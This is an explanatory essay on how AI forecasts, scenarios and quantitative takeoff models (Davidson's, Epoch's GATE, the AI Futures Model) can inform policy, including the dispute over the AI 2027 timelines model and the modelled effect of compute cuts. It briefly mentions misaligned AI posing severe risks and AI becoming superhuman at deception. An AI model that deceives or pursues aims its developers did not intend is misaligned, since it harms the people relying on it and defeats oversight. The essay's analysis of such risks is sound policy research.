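# AI Forecasts and Scenarios as Guides to AI Policy

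## What are AI forecasts and scenarios, and what must they tell a policymaker?

AI forecasts and scenarios are attempts to describe how artificial intelligence will, or could, develop over the coming years and decades. A forecast gives the likelihood of an event or value by a given time. A scenario is a connected account of how events could unfold, with or without a probability. Governments, think tanks and small research groups publish both, usually hoping to influence the decisions of people with power over AI policy.

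Much of the argument concerns *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, though publishers define it differently. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best people at all cognitive work. The *takeoff* is the period between the two, though people also use the word for the speed of the change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if months to years, and slow if decades or more. *Compute* is the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems, and forecasters like it because they can count it. A *misaligned* system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

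### Forecasts, models and stories

A typical forecast comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median estimate gave machines a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047; a year earlier, the same question had produced a date of 2060. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), compares the 2047 date with the 2023 survey's date for the full automation of labour, which was 2116. The two questions sound similar, but their answers are 69 years apart, so it is worth checking exactly what a forecast predicts.

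Some forecasts come from a *quantitative model*, a set of equations with estimated inputs that turns assumptions about AI into dates, rates or probabilities. A well-known example is Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which uses estimates of how readily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast training gets more efficient to produce a range of possible takeoff speeds. Sarma and colleagues warn that the result depends mostly on the assumptions about automating research, and that nobody knows those values well.

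Scenarios have different purposes. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a predictive scenario. It describes what they expected to happen, from the AI systems of that time to AI that automates AI research.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, is exploratory, meaning that it describes what could happen without predicting what will. In "Slow Burn", one of its five scenarios, progress slows and security measures contain most of the harm. In "Take-Off", another, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and misaligned systems pose severe risks. The office gives no likelihoods and expects the real future to mix elements of all five. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built another exploratory set, *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, around whether progress is fast or gradual and whether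 one developer dominates or several compete. It has five core scenarios, each with two possible endings.

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a prescriptive scenario that the group describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

A critic needs to know whether a scenario is predictive, prescriptive or exploratory. If 2027 passes without dramatic changes from AI, that counts against a scenario that predicted them, but barely counts against a prescriptive one. A prescriptive scenario is wrong only if its plan would fail or no government could be persuaded to try it. A set of exploratory scenarios is flawed if it leaves out the future that matters.

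An *intervention* is a law, agreement, standard, investment or company policy meant to change how AI turns out. One intervention that CFG defines is a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, to restrict the development of AI models above a threshold of compute, risk or capability. The restriction could apply everywhere or exempt designated international companies.

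A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of an outcome given that some other event, such as the adoption of a policy, has happened. For example, a forecaster could estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2035 if CFG's agreement is in force, and the chance if it is not. *AI 2040* gives two dates in a similar form, 2030 without decisive government action and 2040 with it, but they are part of a story and have no probabilities attached.

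### From nuclear war to AI

Scenario writing for planners began in the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, then a young analyst at RAND, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to the business magazine strategy+business.

The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous. In 1967 two of its planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, looking ahead to the year 2000. The exercise produced two scenarios. One was a world of free trade and continued growth, which Shell renamed the "Belle Epoque". The other was a "world of internal contradictions", full of protectionism and state direction, in which the big oil companies declined and died. Until then Shell's planners had relied on five-year forecasts from a computer model, which showed steady expansion. *Three Decades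 of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) reports Wack's complaint that forecasts tend to go wrong when a company needs them most. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will look much like today, which works until there is a major shift.

Wack later claimed that Shell's 1972 scenarios had let the company foresee the rise in oil prices that followed the embargo of winter 1973–1974, and this claim greatly improved the method's reputation. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), an archival history, argues that Wack and his followers built up something of a myth, and that Shell used its scenarios largely to persuade. Shell wanted to change how its own managers saw the future of oil, and it passed early scenarios to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil producers' organisation. A scenario can evidently be useful to its publisher without being much of a guide to events,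 and this may be true of AI scenarios too.

The Shared Socio-economic Pathways, which climate researchers built and the UN's climate panel uses, combine written accounts of how the world might develop with modelled social and economic baselines. CFG names them among the models for its own work, along with Shell's energy scenarios and "What 2026 looks like", a single detailed AI timeline that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, four years before *AI 2027*.

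Forecasts and trend data on AI come from several kinds of source. Epoch AI and METR, two research organisations, measure trends in compute and in what AI systems can do. Metaculus and Manifold collect probabilities from large crowds of forecasters, while the Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of experts. Heads of AI companies also make predictions, but Sarma and colleagues note a circularity in these, because the firms with the boldest timelines are often the ones investing most heavily on the basis of them. Most of this work appears on organisations' blogs, discussion forums and forecasting platforms, and little of it in academic journals. Language models drafted most of the RAND review's text, which its human authors directed, checked and revised.

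### Why a date or a probability does not rank policies

Suppose a minister fully accepts a forecast that some AI disaster has a 20 percent chance of happening by 2035. Sarma and colleagues use the same figure to explain why decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts. Knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening reveals little about whether a particular course of action would change that chance. The sensible response to the same forecast could therefore be completely different depending on what the minister can do. A cheap testing rule might lower the risk to 5 percent. Or nothing in her power might affect the risk, in which case she should spend her time on something else or on preparing for the aftermath.

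Dates are a little more useful, because they limit which policies are feasible. Retraining programmes and portable benefits take years of legislative and administrative work, so a government that expects mass automation by 2030 cannot wait for the unemployment figures before it starts. But a date doesn't help a government rank the policies that could all be ready in time. Forecast dates can also refer to different events. Sarma and colleagues observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the first is predicting what a system can do in the laboratory and the second is predicting its effect on the economy.

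Scenarios without probabilities don't show a policymaker which futures are more likely. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to the most extreme risks from AI, recommends judging a strategy across several plausible futures instead of relying on one. Ideally the strategy works in all of them, but more probably it works in some and fails in others. The group concedes that the planner then has to decide which futures are more likely. That is still a forecasting question, but a better-chosen one than "when will AGI arrive?"

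### The two quantities a ranking needs

A ranking of policies needs, first of all, the effect of each policy on the outcome people fear:

*effect of a policy = probability of the bad outcome without it − probability of the bad outcome with it*

If the chance of disaster is 20 percent without a testing rule and 5 percent with one, the rule lowers the chance by 15 percentage points. A policymaker who knows only the 20 percent figure knows that the rule can lower the chance by at most 20 points, but not how much it actually would.

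Both probabilities have to describe the same world with one thing changed, which is hard to do in practice. According to CFG, a public backlash against AI would make an international agreement more likely, and would also make developers more likely to stop scaling up their models under public pressure. A forecaster who compares the futures that contain an agreement with those that lack one will therefore credit the agreement with part of the backlash's effect. The same comparison can also make a useful agreement look worse than it is. If governments sign agreements mainly when things are already going badly, agreements will tend to appear in dangerous futures.

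The effect is enough for somebody who can adopt the policy with a signature. Most people who work on AI policy are not in that position. They write briefings, draft bills or campaign, and all they can do is make adoption somewhat more likely. For them the relevant quantity is:

*value of working for a policy = added chance of adoption × effect of the policy*

They then have to set that value against the cost of the work. The multiplication follows from ordinary probability. Call the chance of adoption *q*, the probability of the bad outcome without the policy *P₀*, and the probability with it *P₁*. The overall probability of the bad outcome is then

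*(1 − q) × P₀ + q × P₁ = P₀ − q × (P₀ − P₁)*

Work that raises *q*, the chance that the policy is adopted, therefore lowers the overall probability by the increase in *q* times the policy's effect. This assumes that the work changes only the chance of adoption, and that the policy that passes is the one the forecaster had in mind. Legislatures often pass a weaker version, which needs its own estimate.

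An example with invented figures shows how much the two quantities can differ. Policy X is a drastic measure that few governments would consider, and Policy Y is a modest one that already has some support.

| | Cut in risk if adopted | Added chance of adoption from one year's work | Cut in risk from that year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 20 points | 0.1 points | 0.02 points |
| Policy Y | 1 point | 5 points | 0.05 points |

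A year spent on X yields 0.20 × 0.001 = 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points, and a year spent on Y yields 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05 points. The year on Y does two and a half times as much good, even though X is twenty times as effective once in force.

This result depends on small differences in the estimates. If a year's work raised the chance of X by 0.25 points instead of 0.1, the two would tie, and probably no one could confidently tell those two numbers apart. The time required can also change the order. If the five-point gain for Y took three years of work, Y would yield about 0.017 points a year and fall behind X.

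The best choice of policy can also depend on who is acting. A head of government who could enact either policy tomorrow should use the first column and choose X, assuming the policies' costs are comparable. Convergence Analysis points out that a feature of the world that is fixed for one actor may be something another can change, so two people who agree on every forecast can still be right to work on different things.

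The drawbacks of different policies are often not comparable. They include the time spent campaigning for a policy and any harm it does once it is law. Sarma and colleagues mention compliance costs that favour large incumbents over start-ups, and barriers to open-source development that concentrate power in a few laboratories. Focusing on a single bad outcome can also be too narrow. AI might help humanity deal with dangers unrelated to AI, so, as Convergence Analysis notes, the strategy that best reduces extreme risk from AI may not be the one that best reduces extreme risk overall.

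Published forecasts and scenarios vary in how fully they supply these terms. The Government Office for Science deliberately left UK policy out of its five scenarios so that officials could test their own proposals in them. The scenarios therefore give officials several versions of the world without the policy, but no probabilities for any of them. With a quantitative model, an analyst can estimate a policy's effect more directly by changing the input that the policy would change and rerunning the model. Convergence Analysis sees this as the appeal of a model by Clarke and colleagues, which uses 26 main parameters to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe. The group also doubts that any neat causal diagram can capture something so complex and unprecedented.

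The added chance of adoption is another separate estimate, and it depends more on politics than on AI. When the AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040*, it called the plan only "plausible enough to aim for". One reader commented that the authors seemed to assume political leaders would share the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by 2028, and asked them to at least list the political assumptions the plan relies on.

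## How does a quantitative model of AI progress work?

Analysts can estimate a policy's effect by rerunning a quantitative model with one input changed, such as a tenfold cut in the compute available for AI research. The estimate is useful only if the model includes what the policy changes and the equations linking it to the result are roughly right.

The best-known public models share a basic design. Developers spend money on chips, and research makes the software that runs on them more efficient. The chips and software together determine how much AI research AI can do, and this automated research then improves the software faster.

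### Effective compute

Forecasters count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on a chip. According to *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $30,000 and performed about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP a year for every dollar spent on it. Large training runs cost more per operation because thousands of chips need cooling, power and fast connections to one another.

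Counting operations misses part of the progress, since researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer of them. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy therefore uses *effective compute*:

*effective compute of the largest training run = S × H × M*

Here *M* is the money spent on the run, *H* is the number of operations a dollar buys, and *S* is software efficiency, meaning how many operations with a base year's software it would take to match one operation with current software. In Davidson's example, one operation with 2025 software might match ten with 2020 software. If in some year spending tripled, the hardware cost per operation fell 30 percent and software efficiency doubled, effective compute would grow by a factor of between eight and nine.

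The measure treats a better algorithm as equivalent to having more chips. This is convenient, but it assumes that AGI will come from improving and scaling up today's kind of system, not from a wholly new approach. Epoch's team concedes that *GATE* also ignores the quality and availability of data, and that a single number cannot capture everything about algorithmic progress.

*GATE* follows the whole world's stock of effective compute, *C*, from year to year:

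*yearly change in C = g × C − δ × C + N × S*

The growth rate of software efficiency, *g*, multiplies the entire stock, because in such a model better software immediately improves every chip already in use. The share of chips lost each year to wear and obsolescence is *δ*, which Epoch puts at around 30 percent, and *N* is the raw capacity of newly bought chips. Better chips, by contrast, matter only as fast as people buy them, and buying fast is expensive because the cost of expansion rises more than in proportion to its speed.

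### Why each software gain makes the next one harder

Software efficiency grows through research. For its speed, *GATE* uses a law that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in whole economies:

*growth rate of S = θ × I^λ / S^φ*

The caret marks a power. *I* is the yearly research effort, which *GATE* measures in dollars. The exponent *λ* (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. If it is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the speed. The exponent *φ* (phi) sets how much harder research becomes as *S* rises. Economists call this "fishing out", because researchers find the easy ideas first. A negative *φ* would mean that each discovery made the next one easier. The modellers choose the constant *θ* (theta) so that the model's growth in the first year matches observed growth.

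Epoch's central values for software are 0.14 for *λ* and 0.32 for *φ*. With these values, doubling research spending speeds up progress by only 10 percent, while each doubling of software efficiency slows it by 20 percent. To hold the pace steady, spending would have to grow nearly fivefold each time efficiency doubled. *GATE* also caps software efficiency, and growth in *S* falls towards zero as *S* approaches the cap.

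So progress slows unless research effort grows very quickly, and AI might make it do so. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling *S* doubles the amount it does, because more efficient software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Effort is then proportional to *S*, and the law becomes:

*growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − φ)*

If *λ* is larger than *φ*, growth speeds up as software improves, and each doubling takes less time than the one before, even with no new chips. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. If *λ* is smaller, growth slows down by itself. Epoch's *λ* of 0.14 is well below its *φ* of 0.32, but the 0.14 applies to dollars spent. Epoch derived it from a figure of 0.4 for researchers' labour, which is above 0.32. Whether an explosion happens can therefore depend on a modest difference between two exponents that nobody knows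 well. AI researchers would also need compute for their experiments, which makes an explosion less likely than this simple version of the law suggests.

### How AI takes over the research

A model also needs a rule that turns effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do. In *GATE* the share, *f*, rises in a straight line as effective compute multiplies:

*f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log₁₀E − log₁₀T + Δ) / Δ*

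*E* is the effective compute behind the best AI, and *T* is the amount that would let AI do every task. The gap *Δ* (delta) is the number of tenfold increases in effective compute between the point where automation begins to spread and *T*. *f₀* is the share of tasks that AI has already automated. If *f₀* is close to zero and *Δ* is four, each tenfold increase automates another quarter of all tasks.

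METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, has an S-shaped curve in place of the straight line, so AI approaches full automation of AI research without ever reaching it. Kwa guesses that going from half of the tasks to 73 percent takes between about 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. He then closes the loop with his own form of the growth law:

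*growth rate of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × K^ζ / S^β*

*L* is the number of human researchers, *K* is physical compute, and *β* (beta) plays the same role as *φ* in *GATE*. The exponents *α* (alpha) and *ζ* (zeta) set how much labour and compute contribute. Researchers work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. When AI can do half of all tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many researchers, and when AI can do 99 percent, each gets a hundred times as many.

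Near the middle of Kwa's ranges, *α* is about 0.2, so a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up software progress only about two and a half times. Compute has a larger exponent, about 0.7, and Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. This growth alone nearly doubles research output each year, before accounting for the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

A computer runs these equations forward in small time steps. More effective compute raises *f*, which speeds up research. Faster research raises *S*, which increases effective compute again.

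### Davidson's model, GATE and the AI Futures Model

Davidson measured the length of a takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that adopting the AI would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. Davidson calls the 20 percent threshold fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5 percent, and by 50 percent AI might already have transformed the economy.

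His best guess was that the last stage of this takeoff would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. The evidence is thin and mixed. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, which suggests that a modest increase in scale can greatly increase ability. But people may already have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive work done in 1700 with machines that cannot do the rest, which suggests that the last stage could need far more compute than the first.

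Davidson estimated the length of the takeoff in stages. With investment by humans alone, effective compute in the largest training run would grow about threefold a year, and a 10,000-fold gap would take eight years to cross. He then added bottlenecks, which lengthened the takeoff to 12 years. Letting AI automate part of the research, and part of the economy that pays for it, shortened the takeoff to five years.

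Epoch's *GATE* focuses more on the economy. In the model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, chips, research and other capital to maximize long-run consumption. Automation makes the world richer, which leads to more investment in AI, and AI improves. *GATE* does not count human and AI researchers separately, so AI speeds up research mainly by providing more money for it. Tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the whole economy. Under one setting within Epoch's range, for example, unlimited labour on a third of all tasks would multiply the combined output of all tasks by only 2.25.

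No real government or market invests as wisely as this planner, so Epoch warns that *GATE* may overstate investment. Users can therefore turn on one option that lowers the returns to research and another that makes the planner uncertain how far automation will go. They can also assume either that workers move freely to the remaining tasks or that they cannot move at all, though the truth is presumably somewhere in between.

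The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) leaves out the wider economy and follows one leading AI company in more detail. It estimates how much effective compute would be enough for an Automated Coder, an AI system that could replace the company's whole coding staff. The estimate relies on the trend in AI systems' *time horizon*, which METR measures. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The model uses a chosen time horizon as the threshold for an Automated Coder.

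The next stage is about *research taste*, meaning skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. It ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher and which can do all the company's AI research. The model then continues to superintelligence, defined here as AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

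Better coding helps less and less as progress continues, because the company runs short of compute for experiments. The fastest takeoffs therefore depend on research taste. With everything else held fixed, each doubling of research speed from improved taste would take less time than the last in 38 percent of the project's simulations. With the project's median inputs, each doubling would take 20 percent longer than the last, and takeoff would need more chips to keep going.

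| Model | What it follows | Main inputs | Main outputs | Central result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff model | Software research, hardware research and the economy | Compute needed for AGI, the gap from 20 to 100 percent of tasks, growth in spending, returns to research | Length of takeoff, date of AGI | Takeoff of about 3 years; AGI in 2043 |
| *GATE* | The world economy and its investment in AI | Compute needed for full automation, size of the gap, returns to research, how well tasks substitute for one another | World output, investment, share of tasks automated | AGI in 2034 with median inputs, according to the AI Futures Project |
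| AI Futures Model | One leading AI company | Time-horizon trend, forecasts of compute and staff, speed of improvement in research taste | Dates for automated coding, automated research and superintelligence | Superhuman coder in December 2031, with co-author Eli Lifland's median inputs |

The dates in the last column refer to different events, so they are not directly comparable. None of the models forecasts whether the outcome will be good. Davidson notes that his model can predict when AI could add $10 trillion a year to world output, but not when AI will become superhuman at deception or whether a misaligned system will kill everyone. An analyst who wants to know how a policy changes the chance of disaster has to estimate separately how that chance depends on the dates.

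### From uncertain inputs to a spread of dates

One run of a model gives one date. Because modellers are unsure of the inputs, they use *Monte Carlo sampling* to produce a range of dates. They set a range for each input and decide which values in it are more likely. The computer picks a value for every input, runs the model, records the date and repeats this with new values. If 300 out of 1,000 runs reach AGI before 2032, the model gives a 30 percent chance of AGI by then.

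Davidson got a wide spread of takeoff lengths this way. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs, less than 2.9 years in half of them, and more than 12.5 years in a tenth. The median is well below the five years of his best-guess run, partly because some combinations of inputs are impossible. If AGI is easy to train, the gap between 20 percent and 100 percent of tasks can't be enormous. Ruling out those combinations reduced the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold and the median takeoff to four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work removed another year.

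The spread also depends on whether the inputs are correlated. Kwa drew his basic inputs independently. The AI Futures Project links the speed at which AI improves at coding to the speed at which it improves at research taste, so in its simulations an early start tends to come with a fast takeoff. Kokotajlo, a co-author of the model, isn't sure this is right. He suggests that if AGI comes late, the world will have accumulated so many chips that takeoff could be extremely fast.

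A modeller can find out which inputs matter most by fixing one at a time and letting the others vary. When Kwa did this with his eight-input model, the two that mattered most were the rising difficulty of software research and the amount of effective compute needed to automate more tasks. His median date for AI doing 99 percent of AI research is 2032. Setting the difficulty exponent *β* at 0.9, near the top of its range, delays the median only to 2034. The median moves past 2036 only when both inputs have pessimistic values.

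One of the AI Futures Model's 33 inputs sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. According to METR, changing this input alone could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo reports that, with his own settings, replacing the accelerating trend with a steady exponential one delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If he also assumes that the horizon doubles every four months, as it had recently been doing, the date becomes 2030. A policymaker who saw only the median could not tell how much it depended on the choice of curve.

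### Which inputs has anyone measured?

Chip prices and speeds are public, companies report much of their spending, and METR times people on the tasks it gives to AI. Software efficiency is harder to measure. Studies cited in *GATE* found that the compute needed for a given benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months, which means efficiency multiplies by 1.7 to 2.5 each year. Kwa starts his model with efficiency multiplying by five each year. He considers the two main uncertainties in forecasting timelines to be the measurement of algorithmic progress and the relationship between effective compute and the automation of real tasks.

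Some inputs are less solid than they look. Epoch took its figure for the returns to researchers' labour mainly from Stockfish, a chess program, because Stockfish had by far the best data. Epoch estimated yearly spending on software research at $5 billion by multiplying a rough estimate of 50,000 researchers by $100,000 each. Both methods are reasonable when there is nothing better, but a chess program may be a poor guide to research on language models.

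Other inputs come from asking people. The AI Futures team polled AI researchers to estimate how much software progress depends on compute for experiments. Kwa describes his ranges as educated guesses, taken from other timelines models and from "asking around". His date is close to the AI Futures Project's, which he takes as a sign that its conclusions hold up in a simpler model. That is a fair inference, but the agreement is weak evidence that the date is correct, because he based his model on theirs and borrowed some of his ranges.

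The remaining inputs are judgements. Nobody has measured how much effective compute AGI needs or how wide Davidson's gap is. Kokotajlo asks whether an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of one month or of 100 years. Epoch tried three rough arguments to estimate the ceiling on software efficiency. A theoretical calculation about image recognition suggested that software could improve by a factor of ten billion, a comparison with the human brain suggested a trillion, and the past trend made a further factor of 10,000 seem likely. Epoch called its ceiling "highly speculative" and let users choose anything from 50 to 100 million.

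The inputs that most affect the predicted dates tend to be matters of judgement. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its values rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Its forecasters also adjust the results afterwards, so the published forecasts combine the model's output with their opinion of the model. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible data shortages. The model gave a 43 percent chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years, and he raised it to 60 percent.

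### The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines model

The AI Futures Model replaced an earlier model that accompanied *AI 2027*. The earlier model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do the work of a company's coders far faster and in many copies. The simpler of its two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. It started with a horizon of 15 minutes, at an 80 percent success rate, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a probability of about 40 percent to a faster version, in which each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before.

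In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the equations and the code. One objection follows from adding up the doubling times:

*4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months*

All of the infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029, whatever its starting value and whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs. titotal pointed out that the curve could start at a billionth of a second and still reach infinity by then. The authors had not treated the 10 percent as uncertain, although few inputs mattered more.

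The authors had two reasons to expect acceleration. Moving from one-month tasks to two-month tasks may take fewer new skills than moving from one day to two. And if AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, the horizon should at some point rise sharply. titotal doubted the first claim, because an amateur can often complete a week-long job with tutorials, while a year-long job needs experience. Even if both claims are right, they support acceleration in general, not this particular curve. There were only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

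The other main objection was that the model made little use of data. The authors' preferred method was to fit a curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, a METR test of machine-learning engineering, to estimate when AI would match the best human. But the code used each forecaster's own range of dates instead of that curve. The curve gave a range of early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed the estimates. titotal replied, reasonably, that readers would have assumed a closer connection.

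*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, also posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, disagrees with most of the criticisms and does not accept that the model was bad, but it concedes "important limitations and a few outright errors". Correcting everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved Lifland's median date for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The response also argues that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that vibes with a model are better than vibes alone.

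I think a reader can accept that argument and still agree with titotal on the main point. Writing guesses down as equations allowed two outsiders to find mistakes that shifted the forecast by more than two years, which nobody could have done with an unexplained hunch. But the equations also made the guesses look like measurements.

The new model, which came out in December 2025, goes further than those corrections. With Lifland's median inputs and an accelerating time horizon, the old method gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder and the new one gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks the five years down roughly as follows:

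| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI helping with research before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments as a limit on software progress | 1 year |

The two-year change came partly from the growth law. The earlier model included an unintended assumption that software does not get harder to improve, which amounts to setting *φ* at zero. Under that assumption, if AI doubled research effort, the speed of software progress would permanently double. A bug had also exaggerated how much AI would help with research in the meantime.

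The old model's Monte Carlo runs did not reveal this. Sampling accounts for uncertainty about the inputs, but every run uses the same equations, and if those are wrong, the whole distribution of dates is in the wrong place. The new model gives only a 9 percent chance that the superhuman coder will arrive before the old model's median date. The project says that improvements to the modelling changed its views more than any new evidence about AI did.

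The argument about the curve continues. With its median inputs, the new model still has an accelerating time horizon, but users can now adjust the rate and can choose a steady exponential instead. Kwa thinks the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the rate, and he left it out of his own model. Kokotajlo calls it the best single source of evidence but is nervous about relying on it so much. He would prefer to extrapolate *uplift*, meaning how much AI speeds up programmers, if anyone had measured it regularly for several years. The AI Futures Project updated its timelines in April 2026 and again in August, when it added methods based on uplift and on AI companies' revenue.

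## What does such a model say about cutting the compute used for AI research?

The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting an AI company's research compute to a tenth would make its takeoff last about six times as long, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. In *Plan A*, the project's list of research questions, Larsen (2026) calls this modelling central to judging any attempt to govern compute, because limits on compute are the main way to slow AI down.

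Research compute here means the chips a company uses for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training its best new models. Chips that serve customers don't count. The model assumes that the cut shrinks all three uses by the same proportion. A real company would probably move its remaining chips to where they helped most, so this assumption somewhat overstates the slowdown.

The baseline company's inputs have stopped growing, so it keeps the compute it has when takeoff begins. The other company drops to a tenth of that compute and stays there. Companies today add chips every year, so the slowdown relative to business as usual would be more than sixfold.

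### Why a sudden cut breaks the older models

Davidson's model and *GATE* multiply physical compute by software efficiency, as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains. The AI Futures Model did the same. The project's analysis of the compute cut takes physical compute here to mean all the compute a company has used for training so far. Multiplying the two causes little trouble while compute use grows smoothly. It works less well for a sudden cut, which reduces the compute the company can use from then on but not the amount it has already used.

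An analyst using the older formula can represent the cut in two ways, both inaccurate. She can divide the accumulated compute by ten, but this exaggerates the slowdown. The company's best AI becomes far weaker overnight in the model, when in reality the company still has the system, can keep improving it and can use it for research. Or she can leave the accumulated compute alone and let it grow more slowly. Each software improvement then upgrades all the training the company did in earlier years, so the model understates the slowdown, showing progress slowed by only about half or less.

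The newer version applies software efficiency only to compute that the company spends from now on:

*yearly change in E = T × S*

*E* is effective compute, *T* is the physical compute used for training each year, and *S* is software efficiency. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has accumulated 100 units of training and was adding 100 a year until a cut reduced this to 10 a year. Software efficiency is 1 at the time of the cut and doubles over the next year.

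| Treatment of past training | Effective compute just after the cut | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Divide it by ten | 10 | 40 |
| Keep it and upgrade it with new software | 100 | 220 |
| Keep it and apply new software only to new compute | 100 | 114 |

The third row is the only one in which the company keeps every system it has already trained and must pay for any better one.

This version simplifies AI development by treating it as one continuous training run that never restarts. In practice, developers sometimes start again, for instance to try a new architecture, and rebuilding with a tenth of the compute would take much longer. The project therefore thinks a real cut would probably slow progress somewhat more than it estimated.

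### Deriving the slowdown

The pace of progress is the yearly growth rate of *E*, which equals *T × S / E*. When the cut divides *T* by ten, the pace immediately falls to a tenth. It then partly recovers, because software keeps improving and each new unit of compute is worth more compared with what the company has already accumulated. If *T* stays fixed, the pace settles where it equals the growth rate of software, *g*:

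*g = T × S / E*

Software follows the same growth law as before. *R* is research effort, and *β* sets how quickly further gains get harder:

*g = R / S^β*

Now compare the two companies at the moment each reaches the same effective compute. The company with all its compute has software *S₁*, and the company with a tenth has software *S₂*. Call the slowdown *N*, meaning that the first company's software is improving *N* times as fast. The cut divides research effort by some factor *k*, which is less than ten because research also depends on the people and AI systems doing it, and because extra compute has diminishing returns. The growth law then gives:

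*N = k × (S₂ / S₁)^β*

The formula for the settled pace gives a second equation. Both companies have the same *E*, and the first has ten times the *T*:

*N = 10 × S₁ / S₂, so S₂ / S₁ = 10 / N*

Putting the second equation into the first produces the result:

*N = k × (10 / N)^β*

*N = k^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))*

The slowdown is larger than *k* because the company with less compute needs better software to reach the same level, and better software makes the next improvement harder to find. If software gains barely get harder, *β* is close to zero and *N* is close to *k*. If they get harder extremely fast, software hardly helps and *N* approaches ten.

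If *k* = 3.2 and *β* = 1, the slowdown is the square root of 3.2 × 10, or about 5.7. The company with a tenth of the compute reaches each level of capability with software about 1.8 times as efficient as the other company's.

The formula no longer includes effective compute, so the slowdown should be about the same throughout takeoff. The project checked this by simulating the cut in a modified AI Futures Model. With median inputs, the slowdown ranged from 5.2 to about 6, depending on how capable AI was when the cut came.

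### What the estimate depends on

The table shows the formula's result for several values of its two inputs.

| | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| *k* = 3.2 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| *k* = 4.5 | 5.9 | 6.7 | 7.7 |

The lowest *k* is roughly the project's estimate for today. Its modellers drew on surveys and interviews to assume that ten times as much compute for experiments would raise research effort about 2.5-fold. The highest *k* is the value the AI Futures Model implies once AI supplies almost unlimited coding. Compute for experiments is then the scarce input, so losing it slows research more.

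This also explains why an earlier cut slows progress by a smaller factor. When the project simulated a cut two years before the Automated Coder, the median slowdown was about fivefold, because human labour still matters a good deal at that stage and the cut leaves the company's researchers in place.

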